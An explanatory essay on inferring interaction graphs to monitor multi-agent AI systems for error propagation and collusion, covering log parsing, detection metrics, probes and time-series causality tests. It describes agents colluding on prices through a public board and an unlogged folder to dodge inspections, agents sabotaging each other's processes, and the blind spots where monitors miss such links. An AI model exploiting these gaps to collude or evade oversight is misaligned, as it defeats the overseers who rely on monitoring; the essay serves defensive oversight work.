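# Reliability of inferred interaction graphs for monitoring multi-agent AI systems

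## What an interaction graph shows and what an overseer can see

An interaction graph shows a group of AI agents, where each node is an agent and each link represents some interaction between two of them. An agent here is an AI model that acts over many steps using tools, memory or messages. Each running copy counts as a separate agent, so ten running copies of the same model make ten nodes. The overseer is the developer, operator, auditor or regulator who monitors the agents.

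Overseers are rarely given such a map. A developer may know which agents can message each other but not which messages had any effect, and agents also affect one another through files, shared machines and public posts. The overseer has to infer the links from whatever records exist, and may include false links or miss real ones. The list of nodes can also become outdated. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and nobody has settled when a modified agent becomes a new one.

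### Why an overseer wants the map

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network. It calls for overseers to monitor not only individual agents but also the network as a whole: how often AI systems interact with each other and how often with people, where clusters form, and which systems are most central.

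An overseer can follow the graph's links to trace errors. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions per article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models presumably lose less at each step, but the overseer faces the same difficulty, because no single rewrite looks alarming and finding where a false claim entered requires tracing back through the chain.

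Walking back is also how one assigns responsibility, and there is some evidence that a graph helps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested whether language models could name the agent at fault and the decisive step. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the task to Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5. They had it first turn each log into a graph, with a link wherever a later stretch of work reused something faulty from an earlier one. On 125 logs from systems assembled by an algorithm, using the graph raised the model's accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% for the step and from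 67.2% to 71.2% for the agent. The model named the correct agent in only five more logs, a slight gain, and the correct step in eleven more. On hand-built systems, it named the correct step only 29.3% of the time with the graph. Every run in both studies had a known failure to explain, which an overseer of live agents does not have.

Detecting collusion requires the most from an interaction graph. Agents collude when they work together towards a goal their operator did not approve, usually while hiding it. Hammond and colleagues worry about collusion partly because many safety schemes use one AI system to check another, and these schemes fail if the two collude.

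### Six agents, three graphs

An invented case helps to keep the kinds of link apart. An online marketplace runs six agents:

- A plans the work and sends messages to B and C.
- B researches products and writes notes into a shared memory store, which C and D have permission to read.
- C writes the product listings.
- D and E set prices for two rival shops, under orders to compete. Both post their prices on a public board, and of the six agents only these two have a tool that opens it.
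- F schedules the marketplace's price inspections. F can also write to a scratch folder on a test machine, E can read it, and no log covers it.

One week, A messages B a list of products and B researches them. A also asks C for shorter listings, but C ignores the request and keeps writing long ones from B's notes. D never opens the memory store. F leaves the inspection timetable in the scratch folder. E finds it and raises prices between inspections. D sees the higher prices on the board and raises its own, and E keeps its prices up for as long as D does. D, E and F now serve the same goal, keeping prices high without any inspection catching it, and the marketplace approved none of this.

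Three graphs describe the week. The contact graph links two agents if one received, or could have received, something from the other. The influence graph has a directed link from one agent to another if changing what the first does would change what the second does. The collusion graph links agents that work together against the operator.

| Pair | Channel | Contact | Influence | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
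| A→B | message | yes | yes | no |
| A→C | message | yes | no, C ignored it | no |
| B→C | memory store | yes | yes | no |
| B→D | memory store | yes | no, D never looked | no |
| D→E | public board | yes | yes | yes |
| E→D | public board | yes | yes | yes |
| F→E | scratch folder | yes | yes | yes |
| D and F | none | no | no | yes |

The influence column lists only direct effects. A affects C's listings through B, but if B's notes had stayed the same, nothing A wrote would have affected C.

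The B→D row is typical of graphs built from permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, links one agent to another if it can write where the other can read, or if the two can message each other. He counts every message route in both directions because a reply or a returned file can carry influence back to the sender, so his rule would add B→A and C→A in the marketplace. He then keeps only the links where the two agents' permissions reach far enough across the company's systems to meet a threshold set in its security policy. Such a link measures risk in the configuration and is, in his words, "not evidence of direct data flow".

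Agents can also interact without any detectable change in their behaviour. Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared agents' own posts from before and after they commented on a post there. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post commented on than the earlier ones were, and the changes were distributed much as they were for random posts from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence". But *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on the same site, found that early hostile posts in a thread significantly increased conflict in the replies that followed. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns what an agent writes about afterwards and the second concerns the tone of a single thread. An influence link is therefore hard to interpret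 without knowing which behaviour it refers to and over what period.

Agents can easily influence each other without exchanging messages. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had orders to port the same program on a shared machine to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They soon began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes. An influence graph of that conflict would have strong links in both directions, like the graph of D and E, even though the agents were working against each other rather than colluding.

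Agents don't need to message each other to collude, either. Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a pricing game, with each agent seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by round 3. When every direct channel was removed, they still colluded, using a public listings board to match prices to the penny. This is usually called tacit collusion, while collusion in which the parties communicate is called explicit.

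Matching behaviour alone does not prove that agents communicated. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can also move together because of a common cause. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at once, and 18 of them picked the same name for a branch of their code. Someone who saw only the prices of D and E could not tell whether communication or a common cause explained the match.

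The influence graph also doesn't show whether agents are colluding. D and F belong to one colluding group, although neither receives anything from the other. B's notes shape C's listings just as F's timetable shapes E's prices. The two links differ in what the operator approved, which is not a property of either link. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion.

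### The graph as a matrix

For calculation, a graph becomes a table of numbers. Put the sending agent in the row and the receiving agent in the column, in the order A to F, and write 1 for a link and 0 for none. The contact graph $R$ and the influence graph $I$ of the marketplace are then

$$
R=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad
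I=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0\end{bmatrix}.
$$

*MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among language-model agents, uses this 0/1 form, the adjacency matrix, to represent the flow of information between them. The collusion graph's edges have no direction, so its matrix is symmetric, with a 1 in both directions for each of the pairs D and E, D and F, and E and F.

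Entries can also be weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, keep two weighted matrices, one for exposure (whose messages an agent received) and one for realised influence (whose messages shaped its beliefs). They put the reader $i$ in the row and the source $j$ in the column, the reverse of the layout above. Each source gets a score $s_{ij}$, the reader's exposure to it multiplied by the source's standing in the network, and the influence weight is

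$$C_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}.$$

$\beta$ sets how widely an agent spreads its attention. Suppose E has two sources, D and F, and D's score is three times F's. D gets 75% of the weight at $\beta=1$, about 97% at $\beta=0.3$, and about 59% at $\beta=3$. The same exposure graph therefore fits a reader who relies almost entirely on one source and a reader who listens to both almost equally. The formula models influence but doesn't measure it, since Liu and colleagues used the weights in their experiments to decide which peers each agent saw.

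In this framework, every influence link is also an exposure link, because an agent cannot respond to what never reached it. An overseer can therefore rule out influence between any pair without contact, but only if the exposure record is complete. Liu and colleagues build their exposure record from messages, and an overseer who did the same for the marketplace would wrongly rule out the real influence link F→E.

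### Scoring an inferred graph

Suppose the overseer has the message log and the memory store's access log, and reports an influence link for every delivery in them: A→B, A→C and B→C. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, here two of three, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real links that the overseer reports, here two of five, or 0.40. The overseer misses D→E, E→D and F→E, which are all the influence links inside the colluding group.

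The false-alarm rate is the share of pairs without an influence link that a detector flags as having one. Six agents make 30 ordered pairs. Of these, 25 had no link, and the overseer flagged one of them, a false-alarm rate of 4%. The same result sounds much worse when given as the share of reported links that are false, which is one in three. The difference between the two figures grows with the number of agents, because most pairs in a large population have no link. Among 1,000 agents there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so a 4% rate could mean close to 40,000 false links.

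Many detectors give each case a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that such a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two guilty cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the guilty case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but helps little in deciding when to raise an alarm.

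All these numbers depend on which cases the tester includes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) adds innocent groups that resemble guilty ones: agents who coordinate honestly in private, agents who are told to collude but refuse, agents who openly state a preference, and groups under open cost pressure towards the colluders' target. If a detector has been tested only on quiet, honest groups, its false-alarm rate may be low because of that selection. The tester also has to decide whether to count every attempt at collusion as guilty or only successful ones.

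### What the overseer can see

The most detailed view is a full set of traces. A trace is the time-ordered record of what an agent read, wrote and did. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and lists what traces may hold: calls to models and tools, messages between agents, inputs and results, times and costs, stated reasoning, and permissions. It finds that logging tools cover each agent's local activity well but interactions across agents less consistently. To capture an exchange between agents, the logs must record both ends, identify the agents involved and link the two records. Even a full set of traces covers only what was logged, and in the marketplace the logging stops at the scratch folder.

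An overseer who had only the messages would see A write to B and C, but would not see the price scheme. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework, argues that auditors must analyse communication and actions together because each shows different behaviours when analysed alone. An overseer who had only metadata would see who contacted whom, when and how much, but not the content. A's request to C would then look like any other message, and the overseer could not tell whether C complied.

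An overseer often sees only one operator's agents. If E belonged to a different company, the marketplace would have D's trace, in which D reads a competitor's public price and adjusts its own, as shops do every day. Only the other company would have the evidence that reveals the scheme, which is E's reaction to the timetable. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder even joint safety testing between developers, so an overseer can't safely assume that companies will pool their records.

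Outside researchers can usually see only agents' public outputs, as on Moltbook. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that public traces there do not show how much of an agent's behavior comes from its own decisions and how much from its user's prompts. A link between two agents in a graph built from these traces may therefore reflect an interaction between two people.

Finally, an overseer who runs the model can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of collusion in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. Rose and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, use activations because transcript monitors may miss collusion that agents never put into words. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* similarly has access to every agent's public messages and activations,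 but not to the colluders' private channel. However, each probe score describes a single agent, so high scores for D, E and F would identify three suspects without showing any links between them. Rose and Abdelnabi therefore treat the search for an unknown colluding subgroup as a joint inference over several agents.

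## Turning agent logs into links

Logs consist of events, and most events name only one of the two agents that a link needs. Suppose the marketplace's logs for one morning include these five records:

| Time | Log | Event | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | messages | A sends B a list of products | A | B |
| 09:40 | memory store | B writes the note "kettles" | B | ? |
| 10:05 | memory store | C reads the note "kettles" | ? | C |
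| 10:30 | public board | D posts a price | D | ? |
| 10:31 | public board | E opens the board | ? | E |

Only the first record is a link by itself. To fill in the question marks, the overseer has to convert the records to one format, work out which agent made each one, decide who received each post, match reads to earlier writes and sort everything by time. Any of these steps can add false links or lose real ones.

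### From records to links

Parsing turns every record into the same five fields: source, target, channel, time and content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar template for requests sent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents from different vendors use to hand each other tasks. Each record holds the calling agent, the agent it called, the time, the skill requested, the outcome, and the identifier of the task that the call came from. The template has no field for the reply, so an overseer could build a contact graph from these records without knowing whether either agent used what it received. A completed task also sends a result back to the caller, so a parser that only draws an arrow from caller to callee will miss the link back.

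Parsing errors mislabel events or drop them. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues warn that records from different frameworks can have the same format but different meanings. A "message" event might mark the moment of sending in one framework and the moment of delivery in another. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, found that a strict parser can remove a whole model from the data. In one version of their experiment, four agents shared a data store, and the parser accepted only replies that consisted of a single JSON object. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before the object. The parser rejected 309 of its replies, and the experimenters lost all 50 of that model's runs. A slightly more tolerant rule would have accepted 308 of the 309. In the experiment, replies had to pass the parser before they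 could affect the store, so the rejected actions never took place. If an overseer applied the same rule to a log, the graph would omit actions that had taken place.

The overseer then matches records to agents, and may mistakenly split one agent into two or merge two into one. If B restarts on Wednesday under a new name, the graph gains a seventh node, and the path from A through B to C may break at B. Merging does more damage here. If a pricing tool posts for both D and E under one account, the board's log will show a single agent reading its own prices, and the links D→E and E→D will both disappear.

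When a record has no sender at all, the text may give the sender away. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Web Weaver*, trained a classifier on conversations with known senders and had it name the senders of other messages from their wording alone. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The classifier's F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was between 0.88 and 0.98 on four sets of tasks. However, every agent had its own role prompt, which gives each a recognisable way of writing. Ten copies of one agent with the same instructions would presumably be much harder to tell apart.

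A post to a group or board becomes one link per reader, but logs often don't show who read it. The overseer can count everyone who had permission to read the post, as with B→D in the marketplace, but most of the resulting links can be false. If 1,000 agents can open a board and one of them writes a post that 30 others read, this rule produces 999 links, of which 30 are real, a precision of 3%. Counting only logged reads avoids those false links but misses every reader whose visits weren't logged.

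For a shared store or file, the overseer joins each read to the latest earlier write of the same item. If the writer and reader are different agents, the join adds a link from writer to reader. In one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a different number sequence, and both saved their result under the name "eighth_term". Agent 1 saved 52, and five seconds later agent 3 overwrote it with 77. When agent 1 went back for its own note, it got 77, remarked that the value was wrong, and submitted 52. The join adds the link 3→1, which is correct as a contact link but would be false as an influence link.

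Such collisions can account for most of the links in a graph. In one version of the experiment, agents running GPT-5 Nano read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs. But in 61 of the 76 reads, the reader had written the item itself before another agent overwrote it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only items that the reader had never written, the number of runs fell from 17 to two. They recommend leaving such read-backs out of any monitoring signal. That is sensible for accidental collisions, but an overseer who strictly follows this advice will miss two agents that communicate by taking turns overwriting one file.

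The join also depends on accurate timestamps. In the experiment, a single database stamped every operation. If each agent had stamped its own records and agent 1's clock had run six seconds fast, agent 1's write would appear to come one second after agent 3's. The join would treat agent 1's read as a read of its own note and miss the link 3→1. Agent 3 also read the item back, so the join would add a false link 1→3. If the log includes the values, the overseer can catch the mistake, because agent 1 read 77, a value it had never written.

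Requests and replies allow a more general correction, since nothing can arrive before it leaves. Let $\delta$ be how far the clock of agent Y runs ahead of the clock of agent X. A request leaves X at $s$ and reaches Y at $r$, and a reply leaves Y at $r'$ and reaches X at $s'$, each time taken from the local clock. Then

$$r'-s'\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;r-s.$$

If X's log shows a request leaving at 10:00:00 and the reply arriving at 10:00:03, while Y's log shows the request arriving at 10:00:07 and the reply leaving at 10:00:08, Y's clock is between five and seven seconds ahead of X's. That leaves two seconds of uncertainty, so events less than two seconds apart may still be in the wrong order. Agents that interact only through a store never exchange requests, so it is better to use the store's clock. Investigators had to rebuild timestamps after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that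 hosts AI models, in July 2026.

### Access, influence and intent in a shared store

The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues is also a good test of how much a correct link can show, because they logged who made every read and write and could rerun the agents under changed conditions.

Each run had four copies of one model. Two of them each had half of the same problem. One had to add up the digits of 861298, the other had to add up the digits of 659838, and the answer was the product of the two sums. Neither received the other's number. The remaining two agents had problems they could solve alone. All four could use a store that their instructions described as a place to save intermediate work. The instructions told each agent to check its workspace again before submitting, but they didn't mention other agents. A second researcher rebuilt the setup from a written protocol, without access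 to the original system, and ran it again.

| Model | Runs with a read of another agent's entry, original | Same, rebuilt version | Runs where both partners answered correctly, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | only one valid run | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 |
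| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The first two columns of results measure what Abrahamsson and colleagues call access, meaning that one agent read something another had written. The models at the bottom scored low because they rarely wrote anything down, which left their partners nothing to find, and not because they ignored other agents' work. In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing of the store showed an agent someone else's entry, the agent went on to read it. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never read another agent's entry in 100 runs, answered correctly in all 50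 runs with this setup.

Access also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's access rate fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. Its agents looked at the store only once, at the start, when it was empty. An overseer who maps a group of agents and later changes their prompts may therefore need to map them again.

The researchers needed a further experiment to establish influence. They gave each GPT-6 Astra agent a private store with the same interface, so that only the partner's entries were missing. The number of runs in which both partners answered correctly fell from 49 to 0 in the original setup and from 47 to 0 in the rebuilt one, which showed that the entries had changed what the agents submitted. An overseer with only the log could see a read followed by a correct answer, but could not rule out that the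 agent would have reached the answer without the read.

The researchers found no good evidence of intent. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves of the problem in all 50 runs where the partner could read them and in all 50 where nobody could, so they seem to have been keeping notes for themselves. Of 381 agents that held half of a problem and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning. A strong influence link can therefore form between two agents with no sign that either is aware of the other.

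It is hard to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. The problems supplied names such as "C_A" for the missing half, and agents used those names in 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original setup. Agents without a shared vocabulary might find each other's notes less easily. Even so, it takes little effort to follow the researchers' advice to treat any shared store as a communication channel and log who wrote each entry, and doing so makes the join possible.

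### What the logs leave out

Most agent systems record far less than this experiment did. Wang and colleagues found that logging tools cover each agent's own activity well and exchanges between agents less consistently. This is partly because most tools run inside the agent framework, where they can record which agent is acting and on what task, but not what happens outside the framework. A smaller group monitors activity at the boundary, for example by intercepting network traffic or calls to the operating system. Such a tool could have detected the write to the scratch folder, but it might not have linked the process to F, since boundary tools usually capture less of the agent's context. Only a few systems combine the two approaches.

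Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence the logger omitted. An analyst can infer a missing link, and a language model will readily suggest one, but the result is a hypothesis about the run. Wang and colleagues recommend marking which parts of a reconstruction come directly from the record and which are inferred, and keeping the source records for both. In the marketplace, A→B comes directly from a message, B→C from a join, and B→D only from a permission. A graph that draws all three as identical arrows hides this difference. Random loss of records is a separate problem that affects even a well-designed log.

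Trace identifiers remove much of the guesswork from reconstructing chains of requests. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that travels with each request and carries one identifier for the whole chain and another for the step that made the call. If every agent passes on the first identifier and adds one for its own step, an overseer can rebuild the chain without comparing clocks or guessing senders. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a proposal for tracking what agent systems spend, points out that these identifiers must survive each handover through A2A and through MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools and data. If they are lost there, nobody can tell which business transaction a cost belongs to, and an overseer loses the link between the steps.

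Turning logs into links is most likely to fail when agents hand work over between companies. Each step in an A2A chain is a new request, so the agent in the middle becomes the direct caller of the next one, as *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) explains. The protocol does not pass identities along the chain, and each agent knows only its immediate caller, according to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). If company X's agent asks company Y's agent for help and Y's agent asks company Z's, Z's log records only Y. A2A also lets agents keep their plans, prompts and tools private. Companies like this privacy, but *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that they will need better audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

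Even within one company, different chains of delegation can leave identical records, a problem that *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) raises. If two planning agents both ask B for research and B runs one web search, the record of the search looks the same whichever planner prompted it, unless B attaches the planner's identifier. The paper proposes carrying that information inside the existing tracing standards. This would help with A, B and C but not with D and E, because a trace identifier travels inside a request, and E reads a price on a board instead of receiving a request from D.

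European law will require some logging, but not enough to build an interaction graph. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

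Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. It does not require logs to identify the other agent in an exchange. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that when people work with AI, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must keep their logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, so the early links may be gone if an investigation starts later than that. The marketplace's pricing agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

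### Recovering the layout when nobody recorded it

Sometimes an overseer has a transcript but no description of how the developer connected the agents. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads a transcript and assigns the system to one of four layouts. In a layered system, each agent passes work to the next. In a centralised system, a single agent directs the others, while in a decentralised one the agents interact as equals. In a shared message pool, agents post to and read from a common space.

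The tool needs the whole transcript with every speaker marked. It replaces the agents' names with placeholders and picks out the passages most likely to show an interaction. A language model then proposes up to 24 relations between agents and cites a passage for each, and fixed rules reject any relation that the cited passage doesn't support. The language model chooses a layout from the remaining relations, or abstains, and a final rule-based check determines the label.

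On 851 transcripts from three existing frameworks, the tool chose the right layout 93.8% of the time. But each framework used only one layout, so the tool could have done well by recognising the framework. The researchers therefore generated 408 transcripts from a single codebase, changing only how the agents connected and took turns. Accuracy fell to 76.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The shared message pool had the largest fall, from 99.3% to 56.9%, which fits the difficulty of expanding a broadcast, since a transcript shows who posted to a pool but seldom who read the post. Accuracy on the centralised layout fell from 97.0% to 89.2%, and on the layered one it rose from 82.4% to 87.3%. About half of the failures on the controlled set were abstentions, which an overseer can see.

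Even a correct layout label leaves most of the graph unknown. Two centralised systems can have different agents at the centre, and the six marketplace agents don't fit any one layout. Two other teams tried to recover the individual links. Both treated this as a security problem, because a developer may regard the layout as a trade secret, but an overseer with the same access could use the same clues.

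Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, assumed an outsider has the text of the messages between agents, in order. They tested a method that links agents when the content of their messages correlates, and compared it with asking GPT-5.4 to infer the links. Xiong and colleagues assumed the outsider has less access to the target system but more preparation. Their outsider controls one agent in the system, knows which agents take part, and has labelled conversations from a similar system to train on. In the passive version, the outsider only reads what that one agent receives. In the active version, other agents also hand over their conversations.

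| Method | Access to the target system | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating message content (Cheung and colleagues) | all messages, in order | over 0.87, best case |
| Asking GPT-5.4 (Cheung and colleagues) | all messages, in order | over 0.62 |
| Passive version (Xiong and colleagues) | messages to one agent | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| Active version (Xiong and colleagues) | one agent, plus other agents' conversations | 0.87 to 1.00 |

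The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the two teams used different agent systems and F1 depends on how many pairs are linked. If half of all pairs are linked, an overseer who reports every pair without reading anything gets a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The content-correlation method's figure is also a best case, which Cheung and colleagues chose to test their defence against the strongest attack.

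The passive result is the most relevant to an overseer who sees only one company's agent. About one in six of the links the passive version reported were false, and it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the real ones. It also ignored direction, so it could not have distinguished A→B from B→A. Most of the method's information about unseen agents comes from the labelled conversations, and an overseer who faces an unfamiliar population would have none to train on. Xiong and colleagues tested the active version on systems of 5 to 20 agents and found that its performance held up as the systems grew, but these systems were much smaller than a population of hundreds.

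All of these methods infer links from what agents write to each other. They could recover A→B and perhaps B→C from the marketplace's text, but not F→E.

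## Estimating influence from behaviour over time

An overseer with no record of contact between F and E may still know when F scheduled inspections and what prices E posted. If F's schedule helps predict E's prices, that is some evidence of a link, whatever channel carried the information. Granger causality, transfer entropy, Hawkes processes and cascade inference all work this way. They measure how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's, which is different from influence and easier to estimate.

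### Granger causality

In the 1960s the economist Clive Granger proposed a test that needs only two series of numbers. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already provides. To test whether E's prices influence D's, an overseer fits two regressions to the price record, one without E and one with it:

$$D_{t+1}=a_0+a_1D_t+e_{t+1},\qquad D_{t+1}=b_0+b_1D_t+b_2E_t+e'_{t+1}.$$

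The measure compares the variance of the two sets of errors:

$$G_{E\to D}=\ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(e')}.$$

$G$ is about 0.29 if E's price reduces the error variance from 4 to 3, and 0 if it doesn't reduce it. Analysts usually include several past steps of each series. They can also add the other agents' past values to both regressions to remove influence that passes through a third agent.

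The method needs numbers at regular intervals, such as prices, message counts or tokens used. It assumes that effects are roughly linear, that the lags in the regression cover the real delay, and that the relationship stays the same throughout the record (stationarity). An agent that ignores its rival until the rival's price drops below $20 violates the linearity assumption. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* also gives the standard warning that if a third process drives both series, the test can find a link even though changing one series would not change the other.

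### Transfer entropy and the copying example

Agents often choose between actions instead of setting a number. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy in 2000 partly because mutual information, the usual measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, has no direction. Transfer entropy from A to B is the drop in uncertainty about B's next action when the overseer learns A's last action, already knowing B's:

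$$T_{A\to B}=H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t)-H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t,A_t).$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ has

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Take two new agents, unconnected with the marketplace. At each step A chooses "buy" or "wait" at random. B copies A's last action 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. B's own past doesn't help to predict B, because B is mostly repeating random choices, so the uncertainty about its next action is 1 bit. Once the overseer knows A's last action, the only remaining uncertainty is whether B will copy it, which is $H(0.1)$, or about 0.47 bits. So

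$$T_{A\to B}=1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

In the other direction, the answer is 0 because A chooses at random, so B's past actions don't help predict A's choice. Comparing the two agents' actions at the same moment would also show no link, because B is always one step behind and matches A's current action only half the time.

The calculation depends on details that an overseer might get wrong. If B acted at random in the other 10% of cases, it would match A 95% of the time and the transfer entropy would be 0.71 bits. If the log stamped B's actions two steps early, B would appear to lead A, and all 0.53 bits would be assigned to the link B→A.

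For normally distributed variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are the same measure up to a factor of 2, as *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves. Transfer entropy can then be calculated quickly from regressions, which are much easier to fit than full probability tables. For the price example above, this gives $\tfrac12\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.21 bits. But the regression formula misjudges the strength of links between yes-or-no actions. In the copying example, with "buy" coded as 1 and "wait" as −1, it gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53.

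Now add a third agent, C, which copies B's last action 90% of the time. A's action from two steps earlier matches C's next one 82% of the time, so a test that looks back two steps finds 0.32 bits from A to C, although C never sees A. Conditional transfer entropy removes this by including B's last action in both terms:

$$T_{A\to C\mid B}=H(C_{t+1}\mid C_t,B_t)-H(C_{t+1}\mid C_t,B_t,A_{t-1})=0.$$

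*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) compares plain and conditional transfer entropy on networks with a known structure. On networks that branch like a tree, the plain form infers many links that don't exist, and the conditional form avoids them. The conditional form only works if the overseer has a record of B.

Granger causality and transfer entropy can also miss real links. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) shows that transfer entropy between two coupled oscillators falls to zero when they synchronise, because each one's past then already contains everything the other's could add. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) finds that correlation between two processes lowers both measures. This makes price collusion harder to detect. Once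 D and E have both held the same high price for a month, neither one's past improves predictions of the other, even if each would immediately follow the other's price cut, so the link is detectable only while prices are moving.

### Chance and drift

The estimated transfer entropy between two unrelated agents is almost never exactly zero. By a standard approximation, if each agent has $m$ possible actions, the estimate from a record of $T$ steps will be about $m(m-1)^2/(1.39\,T)$ bits by chance. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.001 bits with two actions and 0.06 bits with five. Longer histories make this worse. With five actions and three past steps of each agent, there are 78,125 combinations to count. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) concludes that this growth makes long histories impractical.

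Analysts therefore compare the estimate with shuffled data. They repeatedly shuffle the source's actions and recompute the transfer entropy, then report a link if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. This test should flag about 5% of unrelated pairs as linked.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the procedure on agents that learn two games by trial and error. They paired agents from separate training runs that had never met, so any link the test found was false. The test flagged 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other. These agents try random actions often early in training and less often later, so each agent's behaviour drifts. Shuffling across the whole run removes this drift along with any link, so the real data look far more connected than the shuffled data.

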